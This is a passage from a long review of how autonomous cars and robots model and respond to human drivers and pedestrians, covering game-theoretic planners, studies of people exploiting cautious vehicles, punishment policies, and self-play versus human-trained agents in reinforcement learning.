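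Another approach, level-k reasoning, limits how far each party reasons. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Lin and Tian, 2025) describes it as a way to approximate the limited rationality of human drivers. A level-0 driver doesn't reason about others, a level-1 driver responds to a level-0 driver, a level-2 driver responds to a level-1 driver, and so on. If the level-0 driver in the merging example holds speed, a level-1 car waits, and a level-2 driver who expects the car to wait also holds speed. Starting instead from a level-0 car that merges leads to Merge and Yield. The method gives a definite answer each time, but the designer effectively chooses that answer by deciding what level 0 does.

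### Estimating how selfish a driver is

The planner can also try to work out what the other driver wants. Schwarting and colleagues borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how someone weighs their own reward against another person's. They write it as an angle φ. For the driver in the merging example, the combined value is

g_H = cos φ · r_H + sin φ · r_R

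At 0° the driver cares only about their own reward. At 45° they weigh both rewards equally, and at 90° they care only about the car's. A negative angle means the driver gains when the car does badly.

This could help a planner choose an equilibrium. Merge and Yield gives the driver −2cos φ + 10sin φ, while Wait and Hold gives 0. A driver whose angle is above about 11° therefore prefers to let the car in, so the two parties want the same outcome. According to psychological studies cited by Schwarting and colleagues, about half of people give substantial weight to others' rewards and about 40% mainly pursue their own.

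The formula gives bad results at the competitive end. At −45°, a crash scores 0 because it hurts both parties equally, while yielding scores about −8.5 because it leaves the driver worse off than the other party, so the modeled driver would rather crash than let the car in. Schwarting and colleagues keep safety constraints in their planner, which should rule out such a plan, but the formula can't ensure safety by itself.

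To estimate the angle φ, their software predicts the path a driver would take for various values of φ and checks which prediction best matches what the driver actually does. They tested this on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline was a model in which each driver treats the others as moving obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction model | Mean squared position error, relative to baseline |
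|---|---|
| Drivers treat others as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Game with an angle updated during the merge | 0.75 |

Schwarting and colleagues describe the last result as a 25% reduction in error. Because the measure is squared, the reduction in distance is closer to 13%. Modeling a game between selfish drivers accounts for only a fifth of the total gain, and most of the gain came from estimating what the drivers wanted.

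It's less clear that φ measures a driver's character. In one recorded merge, the driver behind scored as selfish at first, as more generous a few seconds later while dropping back, and as selfish again once the other car was in. A lasting personality trait would not change twice during one merge. The estimate is probably better understood as a measure of how willing the driver is to make room at that moment, which is still useful to a planner. A reliable estimate also requires the two cars to be affecting each other already, so the planner may have to start the manoeuvre before it has one.

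These results concern prediction. Schwarting and colleagues tested the planner only in simulation, where a car turning across traffic let two selfish drivers pass and then turned in front of a generous one. A designer can also give the car its own angle, but that choice sets the car's objective.

### Motion that people take for human

Turnwald and Wollherr tested whether people could tell their planner's movements from a person's. In an online study, 227 people watched 24 short animations of pedestrians on a pavement. Some animations replayed the paths of real pedestrians, and the rest came from one of three planners. After each animation, participants said whether they thought the movements were human.

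In a second study, 27 people wore virtual-reality headsets and walked across a room 30 times while avoiding a figure called Bill. Bill's movements came either from a planner or from the experimenter, who was walking in the same room.

| Source of the movement | Judged human in the videos | Judged human in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 71% | 66% |
| Game-theoretic planner | 69% | 60% |
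| Reciprocal velocity obstacles | 43% | 30% |
| Social forces | 30% | not tested |

Reciprocal velocity obstacles, described earlier, assume that each party does part of the avoiding. Social-force planners move people as if invisible forces pushed them apart. Participants rated the movement from both as significantly less human than real movement, but their ratings of the game-theoretic planner did not differ significantly from those of a real person in either study. With 27 participants, the second study could easily have missed a modest difference, and its "real person" was always the same experimenter.

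Although the planner seemed human, participants in virtual reality felt less comfortable with it than with the experimenter or the older planner, and found it less cooperative. It also started avoiding them later and passed closer, at an average minimum distance of 84 centimetres, compared with 104 for the experimenter and 98 for the older planner.

Turnwald and Wollherr attribute the discomfort to the shorter distance, which the planner's objective helps to explain. The planner predicted people well enough to move like one of them, but its objective included only path length and an infinite penalty for collisions. Passing very close to someone therefore added no penalty, even if that person wanted more space.

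### Evidence that people do not solve these games

Convincing movement doesn't show that people calculate equilibria. In *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test, linking a driving simulator to a room where a pedestrian could walk across a projected road. Thirty-two pairs of people each met 40 times, at crossings with and without zebra markings, with the car between three and seven seconds away. Both people were told to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe.

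The mixed equilibrium was poor at predicting who would go first. Kalantari and colleagues did better with a model from behavioural game theory, which studies how people actually play games. Each person in the model gradually forms a preference by sampling possible outcomes and guessing which way the other person is leaning. The model reduced the prediction error by 70% at zebra crossings and 67% elsewhere, compared with the baseline equilibrium model. The baseline also used an older payoff formula, so part of the improvement may come from the change in formula rather than from dropping the equilibrium.

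The merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The drivers pressed a pedal, held it steady for a while, and changed its position at a few distinct moments, whereas someone maximising their reward from moment to moment would adjust their speed continuously.

In Siebinga and colleagues' alternative model, a driver makes a plan and sticks to it until the risk of a collision feels too high, then changes it just enough to feel safe again. After fitting each driver's tolerance for risk, they reproduced who went first, the gaps between the cars and the pattern of pedal use. The simulated drivers collided about as often as the real ones, 29 times in 990 trials compared with 28. That is impressive for a model with no equilibrium, but they fitted and tested it on the same 18 people.

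Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink also object, in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), that game theory leaves out communication, such as slowing down just to tell someone to go first. This is a fair criticism of most game-theoretic models of driving, but it's too strong as a claim about game theory in general, which has a branch devoted to signalling.

None of this evidence supports going back to treating people as obstacles. The participants in both experiments clearly responded to each other, and both of the better models include each person's beliefs about the other. The results count mainly against assuming that people work out a consistent solution, and most strongly against the mixed equilibrium. This criticism applies less to Turnwald and Wollherr's planner, which chooses among equilibria in which no one acts at random and keeps checking them against what people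 do.

### The cost of adding more people

Because the computation grows exponentially with the number of road users, designers usually leave most of them out of the game.

*An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) puts the vehicles near a merge into a queue, and the automated car plays a game against one neighbour in that queue at a time. It assumes that these neighbours change speed but never change lanes. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise such two-player games because they make the car wait and yield more than it needs to. Their planner maps who affects whom and includes a limited number of road users in a shared game. They tested it only in simulation.

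Schwarting and colleagues reduce the computation by turning the drivers' separate problems into one optimisation, which finds a solution that is best only among nearby alternatives. Even so, in their Highway 101 example, two cars play the game and the planner treats 50 others as obstacles. Someone has to decide which people the planner reasons about, and the mutual model does not protect anyone left out. In the merge, that could be a motorcyclist behind the driver who is expected to brake.

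### Tests with real vehicles

Researchers have tested few of these planners with people outside a simulator. An early demonstration, *GamePlan* (2021), used three people driving real vehicles at the end of a driveway. In 2025, Panahandeh, Pirani and colleagues ran an equilibrium planner on a real electric shuttle bus during a merge (*Search-Based Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning Using Game Theory*).

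The shuttle's planner treats other road users as players who can choose their direction, but assumes their speed stays constant. This makes the calculation fast enough to use on the road, but it leaves out whether the driver behind will brake, which is the response that matters most in the merging example. The planner looks only for equilibria in which no player chooses at random, and Panahandeh and colleagues acknowledge that sometimes there may be none.

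The most direct test with people is *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026). Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. The vehicle used a model called Sequential Chicken, which divides the approach into short turns. On each turn, the vehicle and the pedestrian both choose to go fast or slow. The model measures all outcomes in seconds, so a collision is treated as equally bad as a delay of a certain length.

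In the mixed equilibrium of this game, both parties become more likely to yield as they get closer, but neither is ever certain to yield. Soni and Fox want the vehicle to keep a small chance of not yielding, because pedestrians could otherwise walk in front of it whenever they liked. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) describes earlier work that fitted the model to people playing the game in the laboratory.

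The pedestrians did yield more often as the distance shrank, and the model fitted this pattern closely. They won 57% of the contested moments and the vehicle won 43%. But the model's best fit implied that the pedestrians considered a collision only as bad as a three-second delay, while the vehicle's software assumed it was as bad as a 100-second delay.

The set-up explains much of this. The vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take small steps from tile to tile to match its speed. A passenger could stop the vehicle by releasing a switch, and did so three times. The pedestrians involved said they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Soni and Fox suggest another explanation, that people were trying to avoid an uncomfortably close pass as well as a collision, but the experiment can't distinguish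 between the two explanations.

The vehicle's standard software would have treated pedestrians as obstacles and avoided them, so Soni and Fox deleted pedestrians from its map to let it play the game. This left the passenger as the only safeguard against hitting someone, so the switch was also essential.

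## People who learn the machine's habits

The volunteers who tested the safety passenger in Soni and Fox's experiment had worked out that someone would always stop the vehicle and took advantage of it. People who meet the same kind of automated car every day can learn its habits too. Engineers usually fit their model of people before the car goes on the road, but the car's behaviour then gives people reasons to act differently.

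Suppose a car enters service with a model that correctly predicts 95% of drivers will yield if it merges. Merging is worth 4.5, so the car merges. Some drivers then discover that if they hold their speed, the car's safety filter pulls it back into its lane, and word spreads. Once only 80% yield, merging is worth −12. Retraining the model on new recordings makes its forecast accurate again, but it now predicts that more drivers will hold their speed, so the car waits. This confirms to drivers that holding their speed works.

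If the car never merges, drivers lose nothing by holding. Yielding becomes better for them once the chance of a merge rises above 2%, the figure from the mixed equilibrium. But here drivers have to estimate that chance from what they see and hear.

Drivers learn a car's habits slowly from experience alone. If a car merged 2% of the time, a driver who met it 150 times would still have about a 5% chance of never seeing it merge. Reputation probably matters more than personal experience, especially early on.

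### A threat that works until someone has to carry it out

Suppose the car now watches the driver before it decides. It merges if the driver yields. If the driver holds, it usually waits, but 3% of the time it pushes in anyway. The driver now loses 3 on average by holding, so a driver who knows the policy yields to the threat. The car then gains 10 every time and never crashes.

If a driver still doesn't yield, pushing in is worth −100 to the car and waiting is worth 0, so a planner that recalculates at each step will wait. Drivers who know this can ignore the car's threat to push in. To make the threat credible, a designer would have to commit the car in advance to pushing in even when waiting scores higher under its own objective.

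Some drivers who hold have also never heard of the threat, so it can't deter them. If 5% are inattentive, the car deliberately crashes in 0.15% of encounters. Under the invented payoffs, the policy is still better for the car than always waiting, with an average value of 9.35 compared with 0. A fleet attempting 100,000 such merges a day would cause 150 crashes, all with people who weren't paying attention. The crashes would injure people who didn't know about the threat, many of whom would have had the right of way.

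### The crosswalk argument

Adam Millard-Ball, an environmental studies professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied similar reasoning to pedestrians in a paper that appeared online in 2016 and in print in 2018. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, summarises the argument, which has four premises:

1. Crossing a road without a traffic light is a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian weighs saving time against the risk of injury.
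2. Pedestrians usually give way today, even where they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or distracted.
3. An automated car is never drunk or distracted. It obeys the law and stops for people whenever it has room to brake.
4. Pedestrians know this and can tell which cars are automated.

It follows that pedestrians can cross in front of automated cars whenever they like. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the calculation with invented payoffs of 1 for crossing safely, −1 for waiting and −1,000 for being hit. If p is the chance that the car stops, crossing is better when

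p − 1,000(1 − p) > −1, so p > 99.8%

A 1-in-500 chance that a driver won't stop is therefore enough to keep this pedestrian on the kerb. Automated cars don't have to be much safer than human drivers to change the result, as long as they remove that chance.

Millard-Ball therefore expects automated cars to be slow in dense city centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling. The paper compares riding in one to driving through streets full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children", in a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement, or give pedestrians more street space.

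The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* reports that Millard-Ball acknowledges in his paper that people may be unable to tell automated cars from human-driven ones while both share the road. In an interview for HERE's *Will autonomous cars really improve safety?*, Millard-Ball called the model "certainly not a prediction".

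"Exploitation" is also a loaded word for some of this behaviour. According to the second premise, pedestrians now give way even where the law gives them priority. If they stopped, passengers in automated cars might feel bullied by people who were only using their right of way.

### Where the collisions in Sequential Chicken come from

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, introduced Sequential Chicken, the model that Soni and Fox later ran on a real vehicle. If the vehicle is y squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian is x squares away, going slow uses up one square per turn and going fast uses up two. The value of the position is the Nash equilibrium value of a small table of next positions:

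| | Pedestrian: slow | Pedestrian: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle: slow** | v(y−1, x−1) | v(y−1, x−2) |
| **Vehicle: fast** | v(y−2, x−1) | v(y−2, x−2) |

The software solves these tables backwards from the end. A collision occurs if both are on square 0 or 1 at the same time.

Suppose both are three squares away. They get past each other only if one goes fast and the other goes slow. If both go fast, they collide on this turn, and if both go slow, they collide on the next turn whatever they do. When a crash is much worse than a short delay, each side in equilibrium chooses fast or slow with nearly equal probability, so about half the pairs that reach this position collide. That risk gives both sides a reason to yield earlier.

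Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, optimal play by both sides must include some chance of a collision. But this result depends heavily on a simplification in Soni and Fox's version of the model, which keeps the game finite by not letting either side stop completely. A real car can stop, and if pedestrians know that it always will, Millard-Ball's argument applies again.

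Soni and Fox suggest replacing the risk of a collision with smaller, more frequent penalties, such as the car entering a pedestrian's personal space. If a pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing a million seconds, a 1-in-100,000 chance of one deters them as much as a close pass that feels as bad as losing ten seconds. The smaller penalties would be much safer, but the car would be using its knowledge of what pedestrians dislike to make them uncomfortable, including those who had never tried to take advantage of it.

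### Punishing bullies with delay

A car can also threaten to waste people's time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, look for a punishment that costs the car as little as possible. If π is the car's policy and M(π) is the person's best response to it, the car chooses

the π that maximises V_car(π, M(π)), subject to V_person(π, M(π)) ≤ θ

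where V is each side's expected payoff and θ is the most the person may earn while being punished. Without the cap, this is ordinary leader–follower planning.

Researchers tested the idea in an online game about a one-lane bridge. The car that started closer had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took to cross. In the control group, the automated car backed off the bridge whenever a participant forced their way on. In the other group, it also backed off, but it honked and then punished the participant in the next round. With θ set at 2 cents, the punishment was to creep across the bridge, blocking it for about 18 seconds. If the participant behaved, the car went back to cooperating.

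About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. Of those who did, all 16 in the control group did it again, compared with 17 of 31 in the punishment group (p = 0.0016). The punishment clearly reduced repeat bullying but did not end it. In the simplified game used to compute the policy, going first was worth only about 2 cents more than letting the car go first, and the punishment was several times larger than that gain. The control car never honked, so the honking may also have contributed to the difference.

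The method would be much harder to use on real roads, where drivers may never meet the same car again. In the merging example, holding raises the driver's payoff by 2. If there is a 1-in-100 chance that the car will meet and recognise that driver again, the punishment has to lower the driver's payoff by more than 200, which is twice as bad as a crash. A fleet could raise that chance by sharing number plates, but it would then keep records of how strangers drive. The punishment would also delay anyone stuck behind the offender at the bridge.

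### Norms, fines and faulty sensors

Şahin and colleagues object that Millard-Ball's calculation leaves out rules and other people's disapproval. They subtract the severity of the punishment, multiplied by its probability, from the pedestrian's payoff for stepping out. With their payoffs, crossing in front of a car that is certain to stop is worth 2 points more than waiting, so a 10% chance of a fine would deter the pedestrian if the fine felt worse than losing 20 points.

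In a virtual-reality experiment, 36 people delivered pizzas across a busy road. A gap of about three seconds opened in the traffic, and participants could cross in front of the next car or wait for the road to clear. They knew that automated cars would always stop and that human drivers might not. The estimated chance of crossing was 73% in front of an automated car and 26% in front of a human driver.

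Some of the human drivers would stop if a participant signalled to them. In a second analysis, meant to compare trials with equal crash risk, the figures were 71% for automated cars and 72% for human drivers. This suggests that people were responding to the certainty of stopping rather than to automation itself. However, the analysis left out 39% of the observations and selected the rest partly by when people crossed, which could have biased the comparison.

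A virtual police officer, who caught participants half the time and cancelled their points, reduced the chance of crossing from 38% to 16%. A mother waiting with her child had no significant effect. This suggests that fines deter crossing more than social disapproval does, but a computer-drawn family may be a weak test of disapproval, and most participants said they would follow the rules around real children.

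Fear of faulty sensors could also keep people cautious. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* (2025) reports a survey in which pedestrians said they would be more cautious around automated vehicles than around manual ones in all but one scenario. But people's answers about unfamiliar cars may not predict what they do after months of watching those cars stop.

### Do drivers take smaller gaps?

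*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports the most controlled road test. (The lead author is Shubham Soni, not the Rakshit Soni who worked on Sequential Chicken.) Eighteen men drove their own cars on a quiet Dutch road and met a Toyota Prius. In some runs, the Prius had a fake laser sensor on its roof and a "Self-driving" sticker, but the same professional driver was at the wheel every time and tried to drive the same way.

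As the Prius approached at 40 km/h, participants lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly shorter gaps when the car looked automated (p = 0.001). One group's average gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds after they read that the car drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately. The other group read a warning that the car might not detect everything around it, which had no significant effect. Drivers also pulled in closer after overtaking the "automated" car, but did not follow it significantly more closely than the ordinary one (p = 0.722).

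Participants never actually pulled out, so the gap measurements reflect what they said they would do. The information also always came before the last three runs. Participants had more practice by then, which may explain part of the change in the first group.

People's expectations of automated cars seem to strongly affect how they drive around them. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no change in overtaking when the oncoming car was automated, in an experiment that told participants nothing about how the car would behave. Its review of earlier work found shorter gaps in two studies that described the car's behaviour to participants and no significant difference in three that didn't. Soni and colleagues cite a Chinese field test with ten drivers in which those who believed in the technology followed automated cars more closely, while sceptics kept farther back. Personality may matter too.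 *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) describes a study in which only aggressive and moderate drivers became more aggressive around automated vehicles.

The largest set of real encounters comes from Waymo's recordings of traffic around its test cars. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car with drivers who cut in front of nearby human drivers.

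| | In front of a Waymo car | In front of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |

The difference in the median gap remained when the researchers compared cut-ins at similar speeds (7.51 against 9.25 metres). They suggest that drivers may be exploiting a car they expect to give way, or may have correctly learned that it brakes reliably, which makes a shorter gap less risky. Recordings of movement can't distinguish between these explanations. The smaller share of gaps under 5 metres also doesn't fit a simple account in which drivers exploit the car as much as they can.

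Alhuraish and colleagues interpret the larger speed difference in front of Waymo cars as support for exploitation. But the cars cutting in were typically about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so the gap should usually have been growing. The distance figures are also inconsistent. The smallest distance during a lane change can't exceed the distance at the start, yet the median smallest distance is 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median starting distance. The study is useful evidence that people drive differently around Waymo cars, but weak evidence about why.

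The paper's main recommendation is that automated cars keep at least 2 metres more space. The extra space would help with sudden cut-ins, but it might also invite more of them. The paper also raises the opposite possibility, that regulators might let cars be slightly less predictable so that they are harder to exploit.

### When people try to give way

Videos of self-driving cars show a different problem, in which people let the car go first and it doesn't go. The University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a study by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, who analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos. In one, a family of four waits to cross a residential street. The car slows down, and the two adults wave it on. It stops beside them for 11 seconds, then starts moving just as they step into the road, and they jump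 back onto the pavement.

A purely self-interested pedestrian would not have waved the car on. These videos show that people don't always take advantage of a cautious car, but because enthusiasts filmed and uploaded them, they can't show how common such encounters are.

Brown has since filmed self-driving cars at four-way stops in the United States. According to Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the cars take a long time to decide whether to go, sometimes set off at the same time as someone else, and then stop again. Hannah Pelikan, a researcher on the same project who studied self-driving shuttle buses, argues that a vehicle should accelerate quickly when people make room for it.

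This kind of assertiveness doesn't require a threat. In the merging example, if the driver has already slowed down and the car still waits, the driver loses 2 and the car gains nothing. If the car takes the gap promptly, it gains 10 and the driver still loses only 2. Prompt merging could also keep people from learning that yielding to an automated car is a waste of time.

### Obstruction as protest

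Some people block automated vehicles without wanting to get anywhere sooner. Şahin and colleagues cite news reports of people disturbing self-driving cars, with acts ranging from rude gestures to pointing a gun. They also cite a study in which people obstructed an apparently driverless car, some out of playful curiosity and others out of aggression, sometimes by deliberately stepping in front of it. Other researchers saw similar behaviour towards service robots. Some companies responded by testing cars without markings, which also makes it harder for pedestrians to meet Millard-Ball's fourth premise.

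In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired communications professor, for standing in front of a delivery robot run by Avride. They charged her with disorderly conduct after she refused to move. *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Marvin was protesting against the loss of delivery workers' jobs and had blocked robots before.

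A planner could easily misclassify Marvin as a pedestrian taking advantage of a cautious machine, because both stand in its way and expect it to stop. But that pedestrian wants to save time, so the threat of a delay might deter them. Marvin wanted the robot to stop, so a robot that punished her by blocking the pavement for 18 seconds would have helped her protest. Marvin said she plans to dispute the charge and keep blocking the robots.

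## Simulated people in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the planner is a policy, usually a neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs an action. It learns by trial and error. Training raises the probability of actions that bring more reward than usual and lowers the probability of those that bring less. The policy is trained in a simulator, where a program controls the people around it, because its early mistakes would be far too dangerous among real people.

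In the notation used earlier, training looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ · r_R(x, u_R, u_H) ]

The sum runs over the time steps t, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. The policy chooses u_R, and the simulator's builder decides how u_H is generated. The finished policy may contain no forecast of people that an engineer could inspect, but its estimates of which actions lead to high reward still depend on the simulated people it trained with.

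Suppose a car practises the merging example thousands of times in each of two simulators, with the same learning algorithm and objective. If the simulated drivers ignore the car and brake at random one time in ten, merging averages −89 and the car learns to wait. If they always brake for it, merging averages 10 and the car learns to merge. On a real road where 85% of drivers yield, the car that learned to merge would average −6.5 per attempt.

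### When the other drivers are learning too

A simulator can also contain several agents that learn at once. In independent learning, each agent runs its own learning algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment, like the road surface, even though the others change during training and the road surface doesn't.

In the merging example, suppose the car and the driver each start by choosing between their two actions with equal probability. Merging then earns the car −45 on average, so the car starts learning to wait. Holding speed earns the driver −50 on average and yielding earns −2, so the driver starts learning to yield. If the driver's chance of yielding rises above 91% first, merging becomes worthwhile for the car and the two settle on Merge and Yield. If the car's chance of merging falls below 2% first, holding speed becomes better for the driver and they settle on Wait and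 Hold. Which outcome they reach depends on luck and on how fast each one learns. The car's experience also goes out of date, because its early crashes involved a driver who had not yet learned to yield.

In self-play, the policy trains against copies of itself. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, explain that this is appealing because the other players improve whenever the policy does, so the practice gets harder automatically. Self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go players without learning from human games.

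Those games are purely competitive, which makes a wrong model of the other player less harmful. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two tiny games. In the competitive game, the machine plans for a perfect opponent and picks the move that guarantees it at least 3 points. When the human makes a mistake, the machine gets 7. In the cooperative game, the machine plans for a perfect partner and picks the move that could earn them both 8. When the human makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst possible result.

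Driving is partly cooperative, since nobody wants a crash, but each driver would rather go first. Copies of one policy can settle on any convention that works among themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that if cars are rewarded only for reaching a destination safely, they may learn to get there in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

### Crowds that ignore the robot and crowds that make way

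A policy trained among simulated people who never react can learn to keep well away from people or wait until they have gone, which is a learned form of freezing. It can instead learn to drive straight at people if the simulated ones always make room.

*Characterizing the Complexity of Social Robot Navigation Scenarios* (Stratton, Hauser and Mavrogiannis, 2024) lists common shortcuts in simulators, which include making the robot invisible to the crowd and filling the crowd with identical, overly submissive walkers. Trials with real people don't necessarily correct for this, because in most of them researchers tell participants to walk cooperatively. In videos of such trials, the robot is often so slow that people walk around it while it keeps to a nearly straight line.

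Mavrogiannis and colleagues measured how much a simulated crowd that gives way can inflate a robot's results. Between 5 and 49 simulated people started around the edge of a circle and walked to the opposite side, and the robot had to cross with them. (The survey gives the radius as 3 metres, but 49 people of the stated size wouldn't fit around a circle that small, and its density figures imply a radius of nearly 7 metres.) One "blind" robot had no sensor data and drove straight. Another also drove straight, but stopped when it came within 20 centimetres of someone.

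When the crowd used the cooperative method ORCA, both of these robots reached the other side faster than a robot that used ORCA itself, at every crowd density. The robot that only stopped for people also did at least as well as the best of several published learned policies.

In a crowd that used the social-force model, by contrast, the blind robot collided in more than 70% of runs, and the robot that stopped for people failed to reach its goal once the density passed 0.2 people per square metre. A fast time in the cooperative crowd was therefore poor evidence that a planner could navigate.

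In the same experiment, policies trained in the cooperative ORCA crowd were more conservative, while policies trained in the social-force crowd were faster and had more collisions. By the simple account, the ORCA-trained policies should have been the pushier ones. One likely reason for the mismatch is that every policy first imitated a demonstrator that used the same rules as its crowd, and then learned by trial and error. Because the demonstrator changed along with the crowd, the experiment can't separate their effects.

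Submissive walkers are only one reason simulated tests are too easy. Stratton and colleagues ran eight navigation methods through 500 trials per condition, and replaced some cooperative walkers with people who stood still or walked on regardless. These changes hurt performance less than adding more people or narrowing the corridor did. However, even the most mixed crowd still had 8 cooperative walkers out of 15.

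Simulated people who ignore a robot can make it look worse than it is. In Habitat 3.0, a simulator of home interiors, a robot has to find a person and follow them at a distance of 1 to 2 metres. The standard simulated person may see the robot and still walk straight into it. In *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation*, Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues (2024) had the person use ORCA to avoid the robot, while the robot still relied on its learned policy. The share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 57% to 37%, and the share in which the robot found the person and followed them for long enough rose from 43% to 48%.

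Changing how the simulated person behaves made a large difference. This doesn't show which figure is more accurate, because real people in their own homes might avoid the robot better than ORCA does, or might not notice it at all.

### The Overcooked study

Carroll and colleagues ran the classic test of whether self-play prepares an agent for human partners. The study is seven years old and its agents are very small by current standards, but it clearly explains what goes wrong.

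The study used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both of them 20 points. Because the reward is shared, an agent can't be selfish, so poor teamwork must have another cause. This makes the study unusually useful for separating the effects of an agent's predictions from those of its objective.

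The researchers compared three main kinds of agent in five kitchens:

- **Self-play:** the agent trained with copies of itself.
- **Population training:** three agents trained with one another, and altered copies of the best replaced the worst.
- **Human-trained:** the agent trained with a model of a human player.

To build the human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing together and kept 12 to 17 games per kitchen. They used half of these games to train a model to imitate what people did in each situation. They used the other half to train a second imitation model, which stood in for an unfamiliar person during testing. In four of the five kitchens, the agent had to start with self-play and switch gradually to training with the human model, because agents that began with a competent human model tended to let it do all the work.

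The self-play and population agents scored extremely well when paired with copies of themselves, but they struggled to match even an agent that imitated people when paired with the unfamiliar simulated person. The human-trained agent did much better with this partner.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The human-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The overall difference was significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), but the type of agent accounted for only about 5% of the otherwise unexplained variation in scores.

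This result also depends somewhat on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games, some because they were broken and others because the person was mostly watching the agent or getting in its way. They suspected that these people were testing the agent's limits, as pedestrians did with Soni and Fox's safety passenger. When they put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), but the advantage over population training remained. Deployed agents are likely to meet people who deliberately get in their way, so the weaker result is probably the better guide to public spaces.

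### Why the self-play conventions failed

The self-play agents had learned conventions that worked only if their partner knew them too. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, while people used both. The agent would wait for someone to take the soup from the top pot while its partner was filling the bottom one.

In another kitchen, the cooks move around a ring and have to go in compatible directions. For each part of the job, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to move either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way. Carroll and colleagues call these agents "headstrong". The human-trained agent kept to the shorter route when carrying a plate to collect soup, but tended to adapt to the person's direction when carrying onions.

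People could partly make up for this. In the smallest kitchen, they learned which route the agent always took with its soup and kept out of the way. Carroll and colleagues think this is why self-play agents did less badly with real people than with the imitation model, which couldn't adapt. A team can therefore score respectably even when the person is doing all the adapting.

The human-trained agent had no clear advantage in two kitchens, where the imitation model was a very poor copy of human play. The agent had also trained with a partner that never learned, so it had no chance to discover that people adapt.

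Training with the imitation model may have worked for another reason. The model behaves more randomly than a self-play agent, so it may have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training should have given the same benefit and didn't. But the population consisted of three similar agents, so it was a weak test of whether variety helps.

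### More varied partners

Later researchers made the training partners much more varied. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes one such method, Fictitious Co-Play, which trains several self-play agents from different random starting points and keeps earlier, less skilled versions of each as additional partners. The paper's own method trains a generative model to produce new partners and uses a small amount of human data to steer it towards the ways people play.

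Testing also improved, because imitation models cannot fully replace people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared imitation models with real players by the share of onions and deliveries each player handled. The models' shares covered only part of the human range, so an agent could score well with the models and still fail with many people.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training, which searches for partners that the agent handles badly. Its test with 40 people used only the two hardest kitchens, one where Carroll and colleagues' human model had been poor and one where the cooks can prepare two different dishes. Each person played six rounds, each with a different agent, so the comparison did not depend on which people got which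 agent.

The best recent figures on fitting in with unfamiliar people come from driving, although the "people" in those tests are recordings.

### Learning to drive among copies

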